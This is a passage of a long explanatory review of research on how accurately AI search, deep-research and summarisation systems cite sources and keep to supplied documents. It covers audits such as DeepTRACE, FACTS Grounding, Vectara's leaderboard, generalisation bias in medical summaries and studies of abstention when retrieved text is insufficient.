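On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision), so about a quarter did not. YouChat lowered the average recall a lot because it often gave no citations. The other three engines had an average recall of 65%.

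Bing Chat had the most precise citations of the four engines but seemed the least helpful, while the engine with the least precise citations seemed the most helpful. Four engines are too few to establish a rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which makes a citation accurate even when the text doesn't answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

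*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automates this kind of audit for medicine. The figures below come from the preprint. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models, including GPT-4 with web search, answered them. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source the answer listed. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it, which made the test easier to pass than Liu and colleagues'.

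When GPT-4 used web search, 99% of its links worked and its sources supported 69% of its statements, but only 54% of its answers had support for every statement. The average answer contained about six statements, so if the failures had been independent, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported. The unsupported statements were concentrated in fewer answers, partly because more than 20% of the answers listed no sources, although the prompt asked for them. Among the answers that did list sources, about two-thirds were fully supported.

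Because GPT-4 was grading its own answers, Wu and colleagues asked doctors to check its grades. On 284 pairs of statements and sources that GPT-4 produced without search, its grades matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Doctors also agreed with GPT-4 on 105 of 110 statements that it had marked as unsupported in the answers written with search.

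### News answers

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a related skill, identifying the source of a news excerpt. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the Columbia Journalism Review. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

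The tools only had to find the source of a text, not write anything from it, so these figures do not measure rates of unsupported claims. But a system that writes its answer first and looks for sources afterwards needs this skill. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so declining to answer was sometimes the right response. ChatGPT never declined, misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, and expressed doubt only 15 times.

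A broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers ordinary questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. The 31% includes missing attributions as well as misleading and incorrect ones, so the share with a misattributed claim must be lower.

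The EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers and significant problems in 45%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each of the four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure of 45% does not represent any of the four well.

### Long research reports

"Deep research" products search repeatedly, read many pages, and write a long report with citations. Readers are unlikely to check every link.

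In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research products and published results as of 27 August 2025. Some questions were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split the answers into statements, set aside those that did not help answer the question, and checked the rest against every source the product had listed. The table shows the five deep research products.

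| Product | Statements per report | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat deep research | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did much better than the others. But its reports were so long that the average report still contained about 15 relevant statements without support, and about 40 of its nearly 200 citations failed.

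The highest rates in the table are doubtful. Perplexity's average report had about six citations, of which three or four were accurate, yet sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations followed statements that GPT-5 had excluded as irrelevant. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation precision, 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text.

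In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked separately whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the sentence. The researchers, from PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models in their own research agent, so their results describe the models and not the products that AI companies sell. With GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 94% of citations led to a page on the right subject, but only 48% led to a page that supported the sentence. Nearly half of its citations therefore led to a page that was on the right subject but did not support the sentence, which a reader who only glanced at the headline would miss.

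Support ranged from 24% for an open-source model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The scoring was strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The grader also failed any claim it was uncertain about.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems to find out where the errors began. In these systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

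In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of all the errors were claims that went beyond what the agent had received. The rest were citation errors, in which an agent had used a note without a source or had dropped some or all of the sources for a sound claim. Low recall can therefore partly reflect missing citations rather than unsupported claims. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported content, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources that did not contain them.

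Agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of the sentences in these summaries contained an error. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a search together, and 62% of its sentences contained an error. The two systems used different models, so merging several pages may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Kinds of misattribution

Liu and colleagues collected a search engine's answer containing a sentence that said the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet orbiting another star) and an image of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region. The sentence cited a NASA page and a CNN page. The NASA page reports that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is a different achievement. The CNN page covers only the Pillars.

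| Fault | What a reader finds at the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | The claim is missing, though another document contains it | The repair estimate, citing the police report on Harrow Bridge |
| Right document, wrong reading | The page covers the matter but reports something else | The "first direct image", citing NASA's page |
| Repost credited in place of the original | The claim is there, on a site that copied it | A USA Today article that ChatGPT credited to Yahoo News |
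| Altered quotation | Similar words, but not the ones in quotation marks | "Pedestrians can cross safely", where Report A has "Pedestrians may still cross" |
| Half the sentence covered | Support for one part only | The exoplanet and the Pillars, citing CNN's page |

The Tow Center's test turned up many cases of the first fault. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

Tests that check whether a cited page supports a claim don't catch citations to a republished copy of an article, because the copy also contains the claim. The original publisher still loses the credit and the visit, which also matters to readers who want to know who did the reporting. Perplexity had a licensing partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version still cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune articles tested.

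An altered quotation can also pass a check of whether the source supports it, if the new words keep the meaning. Catching the change requires comparing the quotation with the source word for word, and the rates in these audits don't count altered quotations separately. A court would want that count, as the false quotations in the *Farris* briefs show.

Invented references are a separate problem, because there is no real source to misreport. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, first checks whether the source is real and then whether it contains the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, on health misinformation, adds a third criterion, whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose. The toolkit that accompanies the BBC/EBU study separately lists invented sources, inaccurate claims about sourcing and wrongly credited syndicated articles.

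Web search does far more to prevent invented references than to prevent misattribution. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 without search produced working links only 69% of the time, and almost none of the broken ones had ever existed. With search, 99% of its links worked, but 31% of its statements still lacked support. Some products invented links even with search. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to an error page.

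### Why the rates do not form a ranking

| Audit | Products | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, early 2023 | Sentence, citation | Paid annotators | 51.5% of sentences supported; 74.5% of citations accurate |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 with search, January 2024 | Statement, answer | GPT-4 | 69% of statements and 54% of answers supported |
| CJR | Eight search tools, February 2025 | Article to identify | Researchers | Over 60% wrong |
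| EBU | Four assistants, 2025 | Answer | Journalists | 31% with serious sourcing problems |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five deep research products, August 2025 | Statement | GPT-5 | 12.5% to 97.5% unsupported |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models in one agent, 2026 | Sentence with its citation | A language model | 24% to 77% supported |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, 2026 | Sentence | GPT-5 mini | 7% to 59% supported |

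Perplexity appears in four of these audits. It had a citation recall of 69% in 2023 and misidentified 37% of news excerpts in early 2025. That August, its research mode left 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported. These figures come from three different tasks and at least two different products, so they don't show that Perplexity steadily got worse.

Two audits that both count statements may still use different definitions of support. Liu and colleagues required a sentence's own citations to support it, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues accepted support from any source the product listed, which is an easier test to pass.

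Automated graders also disagree with human ones. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, GPT-5's judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hirsch and colleagues' automated method matched human labels for 76% of the sentences they checked. Audits treat unreadable pages differently, too. *DeepTRACE* left out the pages behind about 15% of links because its software could not open them, so a claim that rested on a paywalled article could count as unsupported.

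The choice of questions can matter more than all of this. In Wu and colleagues' test, close to 80% of GPT-4's answers were fully supported when the questions came from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% were when they came from Reddit. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and may need several sources. Even a modest change in the sample affects the score. AI-Q's recall was 58.7% on Hirsch and colleagues' 20 questions and 64.5% on a set of 50 from the same benchmark.

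### Whether newer products do better

The fairest way to measure progress is to ask old and new versions of an assistant the same questions and grade the answers the same way, but few audits do this. The BBC/EBU researchers note improvements since the BBC's first study, earlier in 2025, but say the two sets of results are not directly comparable. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, published by Advanced Television in July 2026, still quoted the October 2025 figures, so a repeat of the study had probably not appeared by then.

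Onweller and colleagues tested older and newer models in the same agent, with mixed results. The share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 52% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% with Sonnet 4.6. But it fell from 59% with GPT-5.2 to 48% with GPT-5.4, and from 77% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% with Opus 4.6. All these models have since had successors.

The samples may also be smaller than they appear. The paper describes a set of 130 queries, but some of the percentages it gives for queries that produced a cited report, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 queries. All 14 of these percentages are possible with 30 queries.

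The amount of searching had a larger effect than the model's version. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, each of which runs a search or opens a page. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, while more than 90% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. A newer model that searches more could therefore score worse than its predecessor even if it reads each page more accurately. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came as the limit rose from 2 to 10, and the leading models in the main comparison made at least 73 calls.

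## How often does a model add to a document it has been handed?

When a research assistant cites a page for a claim the page does not make, the error may come from the search, the writing or the citing. Some tests remove the search by giving the model the right document, asking for a summary or an answer based on it, and checking the result against that document alone. Any unsupported claim must then come from the writing.

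### Marking the unsupported words

RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of model answers, covers three tasks: summarising, answering questions, and turning structured data into prose. People compared each answer with its source and marked every span, or exact run of words, that the source did not support. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) explains that the labels separate "baseless information" from "evident conflict". These correspond to the added and contradicted sentences in the Harrow Bridge summary.

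RAGTruth's labels mark the span of text where each error occurs, so they can be used to measure how much of a faulty answer is wrong. Bouke drew 300 RAGTruth answers with marked errors and 300 without. The 600 answers had 4,191 sentences, about seven each, and 534 sentences overlapped a marked span. If the faulty answers were of average length, about a quarter of their sentences contained an error.

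However, the original annotators missed many hallucinations. In a later project, RAGTruth++, two people independently re-marked 408 of the answers, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-marked a larger set of 2,675 answers and found about 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels showed. The larger set is probably more representative of the whole collection. Some of the increase may come from stricter marking, but error rates based on the original labels are still too low. Those rates are also for models that are at least two years old, so RAGTruth is now mainly useful for testing graders.

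### FACTS Grounding

Larger and more recent tests use automated graders instead of human readers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google DeepMind. Contractors wrote 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one, the document compares how federal courts have treated medical marijuana prosecutions, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded.

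Several language models act as judges. A response fails if any claim that needs support lacks it. The judges also fail responses that don't address the request. Otherwise, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could pass by replying that the company "faced challenges", which is faithful to the document but doesn't help the reader.

In the first results, from January 2025, scores ranged from 83.6% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The check for useless responses lowered scores by less than three points, so nearly all the failures were unsupported claims.

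*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version in December 2025, with the same prompts but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which were given revised instructions. The table compares ten of the 15 models' scores on this version with their scores on a separate test of hard questions, in which models could search the web and got credit for a correct answer wherever they found it.

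| Model | Grounding score | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 66.2% |

Most grounding scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the second, third and fourth models is not meaningful. The grounding and search scores are only weakly related. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered three-quarters of the search questions correctly, but only about a third of its responses to a supplied document passed the grounding test.

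The newest models in the table were not the best at keeping to a document. *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of these results, reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test. But its grounding score was five points lower. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. These results are a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table.

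Scores from the two versions are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects companies' self-reported scores, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 14 points above the model's score in the table. The prompts are the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the judges. Human graders passed 79% of a set of 320 responses, while the new judges passed 77% and 64%. The true failure rates may therefore be somewhat lower than the second version suggests.

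These scores also measure the share of responses with no unsupported claims, so a score can be low even when few claims are unsupported. If each response made 15 claims and errors were independent, a score of 70% would mean that about 2.3% of claims were unsupported.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has ranked models only on summarising. Each model summarises the same articles, and a detector called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles it declined to summarise.

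For its first two years, the test used 1,000 short documents, mainly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. A copy of the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms shows that by August 2025 the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 0.8%. These rates were so close that the test could hardly distinguish between the models.

In November 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 English words). The subjects include sport, medicine, law and finance, and about half the articles are complex. Vectara's example of a simple text is a news feature about panic attacks. Its example of a complex one is a page from a chip manual that assigns groups of pins to different start-up settings. A summary of that page could go wrong by swapping two numbers.

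Rates rose sharply on the new test. The lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about five times the lowest rate on the old test. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

Vectara changed the instructions at the same time, so the new documents may not account for the whole rise. But results within the new set also suggest that the type of document affects the error rate. Models made more errors on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on long articles than on short ones. Rates also varied by subject, in a fairly consistent pattern across models.

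Longer documents may have higher failure rates partly because their summaries are longer. The new instructions cap a summary at 20% of the article's length, which allows up to about 4,800 words for the longest articles. As with Westlaw's long answers, more text means more chances to fail. If 0.7% of short summaries fail, about 5.5% of summaries eight times as long would fail at the same error rate per sentence. A higher failure rate for long documents therefore doesn't prove that the model reads them less accurately.

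Vectara sells both the detector and a product that corrects the errors it finds, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its researchers have been open about the weaknesses of automated detection. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), from Vectara and several universities, report that models given the relevant text still frequently add to it or contradict it. The published version of their paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduces a second leaderboard that covers question answering and data-to-text as well as summaries. A language model grades each answer using hallucinations that people have already marked.

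### Do reasoning models add more?

Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. On the first version of FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came last, about 17 points below GPT-4o. On the second version, their successors o3 and o4-mini came last again, well below GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Vectara's results look similar, with a small, fast model in the lead and several well-known reasoning models above 10%.

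But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are reasoning models too, and they came first and third on the second version of FACTS Grounding, so reasoning does not have to make a model less faithful. These leaderboards compare models that also differ in size and training, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. That would take a test of one model with its reasoning switched on and off. So far, OpenAI's early reasoning models did clearly worse, while later ones did well on one test and poorly on the other.

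### Conclusions wider than the source

A model can also go beyond a document without adding a new fact. Scientific papers often limit a finding to the people studied. For example, a paper might state, "In this trial, 61% of adults with OCD who received cognitive behavioural therapy improved." A summary can drop that limit. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three ways this happens.

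| Change | Resulting summary |
|---|---|
| The quantity disappears | Adults with OCD improve with cognitive behavioural therapy. |
| The past tense becomes present | Cognitive behavioural therapy helps 61% of adults with OCD. |
| The finding becomes advice | Adults with OCD should receive cognitive behavioural therapy. |

The first summary makes a claim about adults with OCD in general, but the paper reports only what happened to some of the patients in one trial. This kind of error is hard to notice because a reader who checks the summary against the paper will find the patients, the therapy and the improvement there. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that doctors who rely on such summaries may prescribe treatments that are unsafe or inappropriate for their patients.

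The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. A text counted as "generalised" if its conclusions took any of the three broader forms, and as "restricted" otherwise. The next table gives the number of generalised texts for 100 medical abstracts. For the last column, the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
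|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Since 20 of the abstracts were already generalised, a summary could widen only the other 80, which were restricted. At least 45 of ChatGPT-4o's 65 generalised summaries must therefore come from restricted abstracts, or 56% of the 80. For LLaMA 3.3 the share is at least 86%. Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

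The increase in generalised texts varied greatly by subject. GPT-4 Turbo produced 30 more generalised texts than there were among the originals in medicine, but only three more in general science. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalised, so there were few left for a model to generalise.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of being generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio can sound larger than the difference in practice. If half of the experts' summaries were generalised, 4.85 times the odds would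 mean that 83% of the models' were.

The study reports that newer models tended to do worse, with some exceptions. Summaries by Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalised summaries of the medical abstracts, compared with 65 for ChatGPT-4o.

How serious these changes are depends partly on how exaggeration is defined. Many people would write "the drug reduces deaths" about a good trial that found it "reduced deaths", without thinking they had exaggerated. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are sometimes warranted, but they measured only departures from the text and did not assess whether the evidence justified each one. However, the most common change was from a quantified finding to an unquantified one, which loses more information than a change of tense does.

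A later survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that models may overrate the credibility of broad, unquantified statements, which could explain why they broaden claims when they summarize a paper. It also notes that DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. A summary broadened on that basis might well be true, but the supplied document would still not support it.

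Leaderboard scores may largely fail to reflect widened conclusions. GPT-4o passed 79% of the FACTS Grounding prompts in January 2025, and two months later ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of more than half of the restricted medical abstracts. These figures don't conflict, because the documents and tasks were different. But a judge that checks for invented or contradicted facts could easily pass a sentence that only drops the word "some" from the source's claim.

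### From short articles to long, mixed files

The low rates on Vectara's old test came from short, well-edited news stories, which usually state their main points near the top. FACTS Grounding accepts documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but they average only 2,500, or about 1,900 words. Jacovi and colleagues also left out requests that needed mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, and discarded PDFs that text-recognition software had made unreadable. Real work often involves all of these. A good score shows that a model can usually keep to a short, legible text on an undemanding task, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a 200-page folder of scans, tables and emails.

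Vectara's new results suggest that such a folder would produce more errors, but it is unclear how many more. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations* describes an older test of 22 models by Galileo, another company that sells evaluation tools. Most of them kept closest to the text with medium-length documents rather than the shortest. Galileo ran each model only 20 times at each length, and took its short and longer texts from different places, so the kind of document changed along with the length.

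The untidiness of a document may affect the rate of unsupported claims as much as its length does. TofuEval, one of the collections Bouke used, consists of summaries of meeting transcripts, in which speakers interrupt one another and return to earlier topics. The summaries averaged fewer than three sentences, yet 309 of 884, or 35%, contained at least one sentence that the transcript did not support. Current models would probably do better, but this rate is far above any on Vectara's news stories.

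These tests also supply one document at a time, or at most a set of reviews. Summarising several documents makes two more errors possible: crediting a claim to the wrong document and combining two incidents into one. Hirsch and colleagues' research agents made far more errors when they summarised several search results together than when they condensed single pages.

Small error rates add up over many documents. If a model summarises 40 reports one at a time, and each summary independently has a 3.3% chance of containing an unsupported claim, the chance that at least one does is about 74%. At the 0.7% rate for short news stories, it would still be about 25%. Someone who needed all 40 summaries to be right would have to check each one against its report.

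## What goes wrong when the retrieved text is incomplete, irrelevant or contradictory?

Tests that hand a model the right document leave out the search, and a search often returns text that doesn't settle the question. Suppose someone asks whether pedestrians can cross Harrow Bridge. Report A contains the answer, but the retrieval can fail in at least five ways:

| Failure | What the model sees |
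|---|---|
| The answer is not in the collection | Only Reports B and C, because nobody loaded Report A |
| The answer ranks too low | Five articles about the bridge, with Report A in sixth place |
| The passage stops too early | Report A as far as "a crack in a girder", without the sentence on pedestrians |
| Similar wording, different subject | A notice closing the Harrow Road footbridge to pedestrians |
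| Documents are out of date or disagree | Report A, and a notice from Wednesday closing the bridge to everyone |

A faithful answer would be that the documents don't settle the matter, except in the last case, where the answer should follow the later notice.

### The answer is not in the collection

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test around the wiki for the video game Minecraft. Their search covered the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about features that appeared only in later pages. One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper.

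Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armour is not a recognised item, so it would provide 0 points, and offered the figure for golden armour instead. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, gave 8, but the correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention. Qwen's denial is an unsupported claim, because a list of four materials doesn't establish that there is no fifth. With a news archive or a case file, the same mistake would mean stating that an event did not happen when there is only no record of it.

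The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without documents and on 56.4% after one search. Even after the search, they gave an answer or denied the premise more than 40% of the time. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

The wording of the questions made the test harder. Each question begins with a short scene based on the older pages, such as a player jumping a horse over a fence. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that the scene was based on, which was related to the question but didn't help answer it. When the researchers removed the scenes, all ten models tested correctly declined to answer more often. People often give background when they ask a question, so the same problem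 could easily occur outside the test.

### The answer is there but does not reach the model

The search returned five passages per question, and for 91.0% of the answerable questions these included the one containing the answer. The remaining 9% probably underestimates how often a search misses, because Thakur and colleagues had discarded any question for which a more thorough search, with ten passages and a second ranking step, failed to find the necessary information.

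When retrieval misses the relevant document, a model may decline to answer instead of making an unsupported claim. In *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on research software, three models answered questions with five retrieved abstracts in the context. When the right abstract was missing, two of the models tended to treat the information as unavailable and decline to answer. The third often stopped without giving an answer. All three scored lower than they did with no documents, because they no longer answered from training. The benchmark counts declining as a failure, although it avoids an unsupported claim.

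Passage splitting has had less testing. Thakur and colleagues split their pages into pieces of about 1,500 characters and acknowledge that splitting them differently might change what is retrieved, but they did not compare methods. Splitting a rule from its exception could explain why the Practical Law answer left out the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the federal gun ban, although the Stanford researchers could not check this.

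In a pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how models handle incomplete information by asking three-part questions and supplying reference text that often covered only one or two of the parts. In one case, the text states that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care as they do, but not what care the surcharge covers. The text therefore doesn't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family, though a reader could easily infer it.

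Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts that the retrieved text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. With a stronger grader, the rates were 85% and 93%. But the models' instructions described the text only as reference material. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the text and point out any gaps, the rates under the original grader fell to 0% and 6%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 30 cases, all by one author, but many of the unsupported claims clearly occurred because the models had not been told to keep to the text.

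### How researchers judge whether the text is enough

A passage can be closely related to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page, and lists common causes. A retriever would rank this passage highly, but it doesn't mention a laboratory.

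*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if the information in it makes some answer plausible. The reader may combine facts from the text but may not add missing links between them. For example, a text saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, unless it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. Text containing a false answer can still be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

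The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Another method, which checks whether the known correct answer appears anywhere in the text, matched 81%, but it can't be used in a live system because nobody knows the answer in advance.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini to grade whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer each question. They found that it was for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages, but for only 44.6% in Musique, where each answer requires several linked facts. Even well-known benchmarks therefore include many questions that the supplied text can't answer.

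The next table shows how five models responded to the hand-labelled questions with insufficient context.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

For 52 questions, the retrieved text did not contain enough information to justify an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 of them and got 21 wrong, and its five correct answers were also unsupported. Across the models tested, between 27% and 50% of the questions received an unsupported answer, whether right or wrong. With only 52 questions, one answer changes a rate by almost two percentage points.

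Correct answers were much more common in the larger benchmarks, where the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues found several reasons. Some questions needed only a yes or no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In other cases, the model supplied a missing fact from its training or correctly guessed which of two meanings the question had. A benchmark that scores only correctness gives credit for all of these answers.

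The models in the table date from 2024. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on flawed contexts. When the context held several documents, even leading models correctly refused to answer less than half the time. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results.

### Why some relevant text can be worse than none

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and 66.1% when its documents were insufficient. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers a whole benchmark and the second covers only the questions with insufficient documents, which may have been harder. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, because a model can abstain from a hard question as easily as from an easy one.

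Joren and colleagues also report that in one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%. These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the figures appear to come from FreshQA. More than three-quarters of the contexts there were sufficient to answer the question, so most of the abstentions should have disappeared.

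The researchers suggest that having any retrieved text makes a model more confident. This is plausible given how models generate text. With no documents, nothing in the context points to a particular answer, and "I don't know" may be the most likely reply. A related page adds names, dates and figures of the right kind to the context, and each makes an answer that uses it more likely. The older Minecraft pages, for example, list armour values for four other kinds of horse armour.

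Retrieved documents can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied questions with no good answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. They sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of the questions when given only the first kind, and on 89% to 99% when given only the second. But people write far more about what is known than about what isn't, and the second kind made up just 13% to 22% of the search results.

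In the Minecraft test, by contrast, documents made models more likely to abstain. The two sets of results are closer than this suggests, because with insufficient documents, models abstained on 50% to 73% of Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled questions and on 56% of Thakur and colleagues' questions on average. The main difference is how often models abstained without documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question, so documents could only make it less cautious, while the models in the Minecraft test rarely declined.

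Xie and colleagues' own comparison falls in between. Giving nine models a search tool lowered their average rate of correct abstention from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the other eight models' rates fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

### Similar wording, different subject

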